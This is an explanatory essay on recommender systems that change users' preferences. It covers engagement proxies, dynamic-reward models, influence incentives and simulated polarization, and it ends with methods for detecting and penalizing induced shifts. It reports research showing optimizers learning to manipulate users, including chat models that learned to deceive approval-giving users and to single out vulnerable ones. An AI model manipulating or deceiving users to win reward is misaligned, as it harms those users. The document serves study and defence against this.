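# Recommender systems that change what users want, and how to judge them without a fixed objective

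## What a recommender optimizes and what it means for a preference to shift

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix, Amazon and Spotify run them. Engineers mostly train these systems to increase engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time, on the reasoning that people engage with what they value. But what people see can change what they value, so a recommender may increase engagement partly by changing its users' preferences. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have tried to work out whether this happens and how to detect it.

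Suppose a woman called Denise joins a short-video app in January, mostly for woodworking. Of every ten videos in her feed, eight show woodworking and two show boxing. Asked to rate them out of ten, she would give a woodworking video 8 and a boxing video 3. Still, she lets the boxing clips run a little longer than the app's model had predicted, so more of them turn up, and they grow on her. By September her feed holds eight boxing videos in every ten, and her ratings have moved to 4 for woodworking and 9 for boxing. The average value of a video then depends on which Denise does the rating:

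| | January feed | September feed |
|---|---|---|
| By her January tastes | 7 | 4 |
| By her September tastes | 5 | 8 |

Judged by her tastes in September, Denise's feed has improved since January, and she would not want the old one back. But if she had been shown the new feed in January, she would have found it much worse and thought the app was broken. We cannot tell from her watch history which rating should count.

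### How the feed gets made

When Denise opens the app, the software first narrows the catalogue. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes the usual sequence. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough step called candidate generation cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A ranking model scores each of these, and a final step reorders the top of the list for variety.

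The score combines predictions about what the user will do. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of them: how long a person will watch a reel, whether she will like it, finish it, hide it, or go on to the next one. X ranks posts from followed accounts and posts from strangers together by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a report on the company's January 2026 code release. For a sense of how the predictions add up, Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

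Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item, and dwell time is how long she will stay on it. A machine-learned model supplies the probabilities, but people choose the weights. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) reports that Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like. The company cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation.

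The predictions are based on large amounts of past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Engineers frequently update the model with such records. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a typical daily cycle in which the system collects the day's logged requests, updates the model on examples whose outcomes are now known, and serves the new model the next day. The new model usually starts with the old one's parameters, as *DIET* (2026) notes, so it keeps older preference signals while adapting to new ones.

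This creates a feedback loop, because the logs record responses only to what the recommender showed. Bhadury and Rungta (2026), in *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations*, report that on large short-video platforms, recommending popular items produces training data dominated by popular items. Explicit ratings can be distorted too. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, point out that engineers treat a rating given after watching as "ground truth", although the system's prediction, displayed beforehand, can raise or lower that rating. They call this effect preference pollution. In Denise's case, the September model has learned from months of behaviour that earlier models helped produce.

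### Engagement as a proxy metric

A proxy metric is a measured quantity that a system optimizes in place of its true objective, which is what its designers or users care about. Here, the true objective is the user's interests. Platforms use a proxy because, as Narayanan explains, nobody has a good way to connect a decision about one post to a user's satisfaction a year later, but a platform can immediately record whether she engaged with each post it showed her.

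Sometimes one proxy stands in for another. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a training reward from how long a user plays each video compared with other videos of similar length in her history. They chose playing time because it is the densest signal available and tracks time spent in the app, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Time in the app is itself a proxy for whether the user is glad she spent it there.

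Until 2012, YouTube optimized for click-through rate as a proxy for what users wanted. This encouraged misleading thumbnails, and the company switched to expected watch time. Watch time is ambiguous, because people finish videos out of enjoyment, fear or a wish to check a claim, and the log looks the same each time. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines someone who spends two weeks watching videos about a friend's suspected illness. The results are reassuring and the friend moves on, but the feed keeps recommending videos about the illness.

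Better measurement can narrow this kind of gap. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people, in the middle of their feed, how well a video matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for identifying a match had a precision of 48.3 percent, so users disagreed with more than half of the matches. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 percent. However, the survey asks about interests at the moment of viewing, so Denise in September would report that boxing matches hers very well.

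Engagement metrics in general also assign no value, positive or negative, to a change in preferences, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender could replace all of a user's tastes and still score well on these metrics, as long as she stayed engaged.

### The gap, when the true reward stays put

The standard way to study a bad proxy is a fixed-reward testbed: an experimental environment, often a simulation, in which the designers know one unchanging true reward and compare a proxy with it. Experimenters have used such environments to show true scores falling while proxy scores climb. Call the true reward R and the proxy M. A policy π is a rule for choosing what to show next, given what has happened so far. Let J_R(π) be the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_M(π) the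 total proxy reward. Then

Gap = J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_M)

where π_R is the policy with the highest J_R and π_M is the policy with the highest J_M. In words, the gap is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy that the proxy selects. It can never be negative, since no policy beats π_R by the measure R. It is zero when optimizing the proxy happens to do no harm.

That formula uses R to pick out the best policy, to score that policy, and to score the policy that the proxy selected, and R must be the same in all three. Suppose the app could give Denise only the January mix or the September mix, and the September mix gets more watch time. The gap then depends on whether R is her January tastes or her September tastes, even though the app, the proxy and the feed are the same. With her January tastes as R, the best policy is the January mix and the gap is 7 − 4 = 3. With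 her September tastes, the best policy is the September mix and the gap is 8 − 8 = 0.

Scoring each feed by the tastes it leaves behind would mean subtracting scores measured on two different scales, and it would reward any policy that makes people easier to please. For example, if the January mix would have left Denise's tastes unchanged, it scores 7 and the September mix scores 8, so boxing scores higher. Dynamic-reward models, in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function, are designed for this case.

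The fixed R still works if Denise has always wanted enjoyment, and woodworking and boxing are only means to it. But then somebody has to know how much enjoyment each feed gives her and whether enjoyment is all she cares about. A designer can stipulate the answers in a simulation, but on a real platform the designer has only Denise's behaviour and her answers to questions, and both come from the person the feed may have changed.

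### Preference shift, natural and induced

A preference shift is a change over time in how a person values the same items. Carroll and colleagues write a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and describe each item by a matching list, x. They calculate the item's value to the user by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose Denise's preferences over woodworking and boxing go from (8, 3) in one month to (4, 9) in a later month. A boxing video is (0, 1) in both months, so its value to her rises from 3 to 9.

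Some of that rise might have happened anyway. Say her brother took up the sport in spring, and without this recommender her rating for boxing would have reached 5. The rise then splits into two parts:

Total shift (9 − 3 = 6) = natural shift (5 − 3 = 2) + induced shift (9 − 5 = 4)

The natural shift is how a user's preferences would have changed without the recommender, and the induced shift is the difference between that and how they actually changed. An induced shift can be good, as when a feed leads someone to a lasting love of chess.

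Nobody observes the 5. In Carroll and colleagues' account, it would ideally come from a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her own preferences developed. Since no such user exists, they substitute a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the influence of a selecting policy, but months of random videos would also affect a person, so any figure for an induced shift depends on the chosen baseline.

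### Five other explanations for the same clicks

If a log shows that Denise now watches more boxing and less woodworking, her tastes may have shifted, but at least five other processes can produce similar logs.

| Process | Example | What would tell it apart from a shift in taste |
|---|---|---|
| New information about an item | Denise learns that a coach she already admires presents a boxing series, and starts watching it. | Her ratings of videos she already knew well stay put. |
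| Habit | She taps the boxing channel on the bus every morning and enjoys it no more than she did in January. | The viewing drops when the app's layout or her commute changes. |
| Temporary satiation | After forty table-saw videos in a week, she skips the forty-first. | Her interest returns after a break. |
| Preference discovery | She would have loved boxing in January if anyone had shown her a good bout. | Similar people who have never seen a bout like their first one at once. |
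| Deliberate steering | She skips baking videos she would enjoy, so that baking does not take over her feed. | She behaves differently when she believes the app is not recording. |

The distinction matters for the gap formula. If Denise was only tired of table saws, one fixed reward that accounts for recent viewing describes her preferences well. If she discovered a taste she already had, her January rating of 3 for boxing was a mistaken guess, and the top row of the first table is much less reliable. Her ratings can conflict while both being sincere and well informed only if her taste really changed.

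Discovery is the hardest of the five to rule out, partly because either the user or the recommender can do the discovering. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in some category. It shows her little of that category, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. If something temporarily pushes the category into her feed, her response can reveal existing demand. Her viewing of the category then jumps and the recommender shows her more of it, though her tastes have not changed.

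Users may not know their own preferences either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) distinguishes not knowing how good an item is from not knowing what one likes, and argues that how well people learn what they like depends on the pattern of their past exposure. Someone who has seen boxing clips only when they were set to music she loves will struggle to tell whether she enjoys the boxing or the music. Some psychologists go further and argue that people construct certain preferences only when a question or an experience prompts them. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether Denise "already" liked boxing.

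Users who steer a recommender can hide a taste as well as imitate one. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. A recommender that treats each skip as dislike will misjudge them. Written instructions leave a clearer record of intent. Facebook began accepting them in October 2026, though Trattner notes that Meta combines them with its existing signals.

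### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show whether a given objective rewards changing the user, under stated assumptions about how people change, but not how large the effect is on any actual platform. Simulations let researchers measure the effect in simulated users. Because the researchers wrote those users' preferences, they can check an estimate against the truth, which no study of real people allows. However, simulated users change only in the ways the researchers specified.

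In laboratory experiments, participants see recommendations that the experimenter has altered at random. Any resulting difference in what they say, choose or offer to pay has a clear cause, but most sessions are too short to show whether it lasts. Field experiments assign different feeds to people using a real service and can run for weeks or months. They measure an induced shift only relative to the alternative feed the experimenters picked. The result can also depend on how long the test runs. Narayanan cites a Facebook test in which extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. He also notes that field experiments assume each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, which is false for effects that spread through a whole society.

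Usage logs cover far more people over far longer periods, but their gaps are not random. A missing click may mean that Denise disliked a video or that she never saw it. Logs can show that viewing and recommendations change together, but to attribute the change to the recommender, researchers need an outside source of variation, such as a sudden change in the algorithm. They can use surveys to ask about what logs leave out, including why someone watched a video and whether she is glad she did. But a survey in September records Denise's tastes at that time, and if a researcher asks what she liked in January, her answer depends on her memory.

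## When optimization rewards changing the user: formal models

The gap formula doesn't work for Denise because it allows only one reward function, and she has had two. Researchers have since built models that allow several, and we can use them to work out when a system gets more reward by changing its user.

### The dynamic-reward model

Engineers who want a system to plan ahead usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. One fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this to people whose preferences change. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

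- S, the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, a set of reward parameters. Each θ in Θ stands for one condition the person's mind can be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the set of actions, such as the videos a system can show.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition function. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a in state s with a person in condition θ.
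- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition function is joint, so a single action can change both the world and the person. For Denise, one θ would stand for her January tastes and another for her September tastes, and a boxing clip might help move her from the first to the second. The two reward functions can score the same clip differently, so the model alone does not settle which policy is best. Somebody has to add an objective, a rule for turning a whole history into one score. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates. The one they consider closest to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time) is real-time reward:

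U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_(H−1)(s_(H−1), a_(H−1), s_H)

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps that count, and θ_t is the person's condition at step t. She scores each step according to her condition at that step. A recommender that adds up clicks or watch time works this way, because each click reflects the user's condition when she clicks.

To define influence, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Write ξ^θ for the sequence of conditions the person passes through. A policy π influences the reward if

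P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

that is, if the person's tastes would develop differently under π than under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy does this. If even one of the best policies left her tastes on their natural course, the system could score just as well without influencing her.

It is unclear what counts as inaction for a recommender, since an empty feed would provide no service. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in one example and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a baseline for Denise's natural shift poses the same problem.

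### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their main example has a single state of the world and two possible conditions for a man called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later does nothing for a step, he goes back to his old self. Bob's rewards are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
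|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In the first step Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, so showing him the content gives the system a reward of −100. From the second step on he is one, and the system receives 100 each time it shows him more. Over H steps, showing the content every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H.

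| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the only optimal policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though nobody gave the system a goal about his beliefs. Compared with doing nothing, this policy loses 110 points in the first step but gains 90 in each later step.

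Doing nothing would always score best if the old Bob judged every step, while constant exposure would score best if the converted Bob did. Under real-time reward, each Bob scores the steps he lives through. Since the system controls how many steps each Bob gets, it can give most of them to the one who is easier to please.

Whether converting Bob is optimal depends on the scores, and one might object that his first score should be far lower, perhaps −10,000, if conversion is really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the old Bob's score can be lowered until conversion is no longer optimal, the converted Bob's score can be raised until it is optimal again, with no natural place to stop. Adding up the scores at all assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale.

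The example also does not prove that influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second example, where an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana, who is tired and on her couch, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob, although the mathematics is identical. An influence incentive means that the objective rewards changing the person, and we still have to judge whether the change is good.

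### Why a long horizon can make conversion pay

Theorem 1 in the same paper generalizes the arithmetic. It covers finite models with two reward functions, no randomness, and a change that cannot be undone. (Bob's case is slightly different, because he reverts when the exposure stops.) Let θ_old be the person's original condition and θ_new the changed one. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the change. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and condition θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

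r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

If the system can earn more points per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then with enough steps every optimal policy changes her. The system loses points only once, when it changes her, but it gains points at every step afterward. If the loss is C points and the gain is at least ε points per step, the system recovers the loss within about C/ε steps of the change and is then ahead of every policy that leaves her alone.

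To apply this to Denise, suppose the app's reward for each video is the rating she would give it, and that she must watch 20,000 videos from the September mix before her tastes flip. With her January tastes, she would rate videos from that mix 4 and those from the January mix 7, so the app gives up 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 points to change her tastes. Afterwards it gets 8 per video instead of 7, so it breaks even after another 60,000 videos, or 80,000 in total. At the rate Narayanan estimated for an hour a day on TikTok, she would watch that many in less than eight months. An app that maximized its reward over only one session would never change her tastes this way, but one that maximized it over a year would.

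The 20,000 figure and the assumption that engagement tracks Denise's ratings are both invented. The theorem's condition may also be false for many people. If Denise already engages with woodworking as much as she could with anything, no other tastes would earn the app more, so it would gain nothing by changing hers. Whether more profitable tastes exist, and whether a feed can produce them, depends on facts about people that the model takes as given.

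### When the short horizon does the harm

A myopic recommender, which considers only the present step, cannot make investments like the one in Bob, but it can still do damage. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. A myopic system would choose clickbait because it brings a higher reward at first, even though it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations and she gives lower rewards from then on.

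In an invented example, ordinary news gives a reward of 5 per step, while clickbait gives 8 once but leaves a reader who gives only 2 per step afterward. A myopic system maximizes only the current step's reward, so it picks clickbait. Over ten steps, that choice totals 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, compared with 50 for ordinary news. A system that plans over all ten steps therefore serves ordinary news until the last step, when it switches to clickbait because there are no later rewards to lose.

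Lengthening the horizon can affect influence in three ways, according to Carroll and colleagues. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained on five-step episodes cannot carry out a ten-step manipulation during training. It gives influence that lowers reward at first, like Bob's conversion, more time to raise it later. And it lets training account for delayed harms, such as the lost trust in the clickbait example, provided that they eventually lower the reward, which doesn't happen if a user feels worse but keeps watching.

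With these effects combined, influence may increase total reward only at intermediate horizons. In an example from the paper's appendix, changing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9 points in the third and one fewer in each later step. Leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step. The change gives a higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Carroll and colleagues also describe a hypothetical recommender whose engineers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets the system learn how to make people addicted.

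### From Russell's conjecture to simulations

Before the theorem was proved, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the 2024 paper, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can do well by making its users more predictable rather than catering to their existing tastes. It is easier to choose items that a predictable user will click, so she clicks more often.

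Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made this testable in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing who its users are and what they like, so that their clicks become easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm would learn to do the second. Even if the incentive is present, an algorithm may be unable to detect it, for instance because it gets no data on the later effects of its actions.

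Krueger and colleagues tested this in very simple environments. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next step. An agent set up to care only about the present should always defect, and agents trained with plain learning algorithms did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this addition, agents often cooperated, at least in large populations. Each learner was still myopic, but the selection process favoured those that had given up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

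Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, could fail even without this selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, although the experimenters had set the weight on future rewards to zero. Because the agent tended to repeat its actions, it usually cooperated right after cooperating, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was. So engineers cannot assume that a system ignores future rewards just because they configured it to.

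Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, and that people who like what they see come back more often. Any recommender would shift users' interests under these assumptions, and the experiment measured how much population-based training added to that shift. With this training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests moved faster and further. The extra movement appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, so a weak system may look harmless even if a stronger one would not.

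*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This test is useful because it separates a system that shifts tastes by accident from one whose choices depend on being able to shift them.

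Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance each for centrist and right-wing articles. They also assumed a backlash, in which seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on her own side's articles later, up to a 75 percent chance.

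A Q-learning recommender learned to polarize simulated users in this way. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing articles, by which time the users had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it didn't try to shift centrists because the simulation gave it no way to polarize them. The strategy also carried over to types of user that were absent from training.

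Tampering seems to have gained the recommender little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and this policy earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the learner settled on tampering even though a policy that did not aim at it was about as good. However, the random phase also showed people articles from the opposing side, so the comparison does not tell us what a recommender would earn if it avoided polarizing anyone. The recommender could learn to exploit the backlash in 30 steps only because the simulation included it. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the backlash from research on social media users but simplified it heavily.

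*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for chat models trained by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this won approval. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. This is evidence about what training can produce, but the users were simulated and the reward was their approval, so it doesn't show lasting changes in what real people want.

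### Drift without any planning

A feed can also change tastes when no part of the system plans ahead. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a user whose interest in an item rises a little when she clicks on it and falls a little when she sees it and does not click. The more interested she is, the more likely she is to click. Her interest therefore tends to rise if it is above the level at which she clicks half the time, and to fall if it is below. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such an interest rises or falls without limit if the system keeps showing the item.

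In the simulations, the choice of recommender affected only how fast users' interests narrowed. Systems that knew those interests exactly narrowed them fastest, and systems that had to learn them from clicks were slower. Random recommendation was slowest, but it also narrowed them eventually. So in this model, random recommendation used as a baseline for natural shift would itself change users' interests.

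Random exploration usually slows the narrowing, but it can speed it up by uncovering the items that users get hooked on fastest. A more dependable remedy, from Jiang and colleagues, is to keep adding new items and limit how many times the system shows each one. With a fixed catalogue, the system can't keep to that limit in the long run, because it must show some item again and again.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, used the same kind of preference list as in the Denise example. When the system shows an item q to a person with preferences p, her preferences become

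p + η (p · q) q

rescaled so that the list keeps the same overall length. Here p · q is how much she likes the item, and η is a small number that controls how quickly she changes. She moves towards items she likes, in proportion to how much she likes them, and away from items she dislikes.

With Denise's January preferences of (8, 3) and η = 0.1, each boxing video multiplies the boxing entry by 1.1 before the rescaling, so the ratio of woodworking to boxing goes from 8 : 3 to 8 : 3.3, then 8 : 3.63. After eleven boxing videos it is about 8 : 8.6, and she prefers boxing. If the app keeps showing her only boxing, she ends up caring only about boxing. The app can cause this change without planning it, just by repeatedly showing her something she already liked a little.

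For this reason Dean and Morgenstern call maximizing ratings almost trivial in their model. Any item a person mildly likes will eventually become her favourite, so a system can do well while knowing very little about her. A system that always picks her current favourite does no better at preserving her tastes. It would show Denise only woodworking, and her interest in boxing would fade to nothing. Across a population, people cluster around the available items nearest to where they started and lose their original variety, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

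One proposed alternative is to keep people's preferences close to where they started. Recommending a single item can't do this unless the item exactly matches the person's tastes. Choosing at random among several items, with the right probabilities, can do it if the catalogue is varied enough, the system can work out the person's initial tastes, and the person becomes less impressionable over time. But under this goal, a recommender would get no credit for leading someone to a lasting love of chess.

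Both models assume that exposure to something people like makes them like it more. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect, and a person who tires of her favourites would not be drawn to an extreme like this. Neither model establishes which effect is stronger in actual users. But they do show that we cannot infer planning from drift, because a myopic app could also narrow Denise's tastes.

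### Do deployed recommenders plan ahead?

A sceptic who accepts all of this could still object that no platform plans over its users' lives. The ranking formulas in the previous section add up predictions about one item at a time. If that is all a recommender does, its horizon is too short for the later gains from converting a user like Bob to outweigh the initial loss.

Companies have published some patchy evidence of longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by the Google researcher Minmin Chen, report that YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait and tested the idea successfully. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its platform. However, the two company papers they cite describe a general software toolkit and a method for controlling how often to deliver recommendations, not the ordering of the main feed.

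Kuaishou offers a clearer case. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time before people reopen the app. That objective reaches beyond the current session, though not necessarily by months. More return visits, like extra clicks, don't necessarily mean that people's tastes have changed. The playing-time reward in the company's later OneRec-V2 report is closer to myopic. Carroll and colleagues themselves treat it as an open question whether recommenders now in use have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

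The sceptic also considers only the model that ranks the videos. Platforms compare versions of that model in field experiments that can last for weeks, and often keep the version with the higher engagement. This resembles the selection step in population-based training, which made myopic learners behave as if they were optimizing for future rewards. A ranking model that happened to make its users easier to please over several weeks could win such a comparison, even if it predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues showed this selection effect only in toy environments, and a company's engineers choose among far fewer candidates, with other criteria in mind. Still, to know a platform's effective horizon, we would need to know how long its experiments run as well as what its models predict.

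### Removing the incentive by design

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to build a recommender that plans ahead but gains nothing from changing its users. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for, and they count users' preferences as an example. They change how the system scores its own actions during training so that it gets no credit for any reward that comes through the delicate part, and they do not try to specify which preferences are good.

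In symbols, let Z be the user's preferences, and let Z_default be the preferences she would have had if the system had taken some default action. The system evaluates each possible action a by the reward

U(a, with Z set to Z_default)

It counts the ordinary effects of the action but treats the user's preferences as if they had developed as they would have by default. If the default is doing nothing, Bob is treated as if he never converts. Showing him conspiracy content then scores −100 at every step and inaction scores 10, so the system never shows it to him, whatever the planning horizon.

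The new objective removes the agent's incentive to change the person without making it try to keep the person unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, while somebody is standing on the shortest path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective takes the long way round, but if the person has already fallen in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this objective could show Denise more boxing after her brother got her interested in it.

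In tests on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. The drift still continued, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics whether or not it gains from the drift.

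So removing the incentive protects people only if their preferences are also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly. Under their definition, an objective has an influence incentive if all its best policies change how the person's preferences develop, even if only as a side effect. A recommender with no incentive under the narrower definition could therefore still have one under theirs.

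The method also requires information that platforms may not have. Engineers must draw a correct causal diagram, observe at least part of a user's psychological state, and make an ethical choice about which parts of the user count as delicate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the required effects without further assumptions, so engineers have to estimate them with a simulation of the user.

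The simplest way to try to remove a recommender's incentive to change users is to freeze a model of each user's tastes and score every recommendation against it. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed would keep getting recommendations based on her old tastes. Engineers could update the model from her recent behaviour, but the feed may have shaped that behaviour, so the update could bring back the incentive.

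## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts in simulation

Engineers could predict how Denise's tastes would develop under each feed they are considering and avoid the feeds that would change her in ways they distrust, rather than relying on a fixed model of her tastes in January. Carroll and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022 and tested it on simulated users. A platform could use it before deploying a new recommender, with only the records it already keeps.

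### Working back from choices to tastes

At each step t, the recommender shows a slate s_t, which is a list of items, and the user picks one of them, x_t. The platform logs both. It can't log her preferences u_t, or the rest of her internal state, such as her beliefs about what the app will show her next. To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with given tastes is to pick each item:

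P(x | s_t, u_t) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · e^(β · value of x under u_t)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how reliably the person picks what she values most. At β = 0 she ignores her tastes. Suppose Denise's slate is half woodworking and half boxing, and β is 0.2. With her January ratings of 8 for woodworking and 3 for boxing, the odds that she picks woodworking are e^(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7 to 1. With her September ratings of 4 and 9, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for boxing. A long run of picks is therefore evidence of which tastes she has.

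The method then trains a transformer, a kind of neural network suited to sequences. The network takes the slates and picks so far as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts that distribution into a probability for each item on the next slate, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the picks users actually made. The training data never includes users' true preferences, so the network learns how preferences change only because tracking them helps it predict picks.

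The choice model is a strong assumption, but Carroll and colleagues argue that they need it or something like it. Some algorithms can learn how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour at the same time. But the standard one requires the state to change linearly and the researcher to know how many dimensions it has, and neither condition is realistic for a person's mind. Earlier simulations, including those by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, assumed more, because their designers specified in full how preferences change.

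### Predicting tastes under a new feed

Engineers can use the trained network to test a new recommender on past users' logged histories without showing it to anyone. The network estimates a user's current tastes from her history. The new recommender produces a slate, and the program draws a simulated pick from the predicted probabilities. It adds the slate and the pick to the history and repeats the process up to the chosen horizon. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of what the user would like after, say, another hundred videos.

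That forecast starts from the user's current preferences, which the old recommender may already have changed. So Carroll and colleagues train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour. A third network starts from those estimates and predicts how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender. For Denise, this method would estimate the rating of 5 that boxing would have reached by September without the app, which nobody could observe.

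### Two baselines and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, rather than trying to define a good preference shift, and treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, u_0, unchanged. The other is her natural preferences, which they again approximate with a recommender that picks at random. They accept that the list is incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders.

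They measure how far a recommender π departs from a baseline with

D = sum over t of E[ (value of x_t under u_t) − (value of x_t under the baseline preferences at t) ]

where x_t is what the user picks under π, u_t is what she has come to prefer under π, and E is the average over chance. Denise's September feed is worth 8 per video by her September tastes and 4 by her January tastes, so each video adds 4 to the distance from her initial preferences.

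D counts only the items she picks, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If her rating for boxing rose from 3 to 9 while the app showed her only woodworking, which she still rated 8, D would be zero. D is also negative when her picks suit the baseline tastes better than her current tastes.

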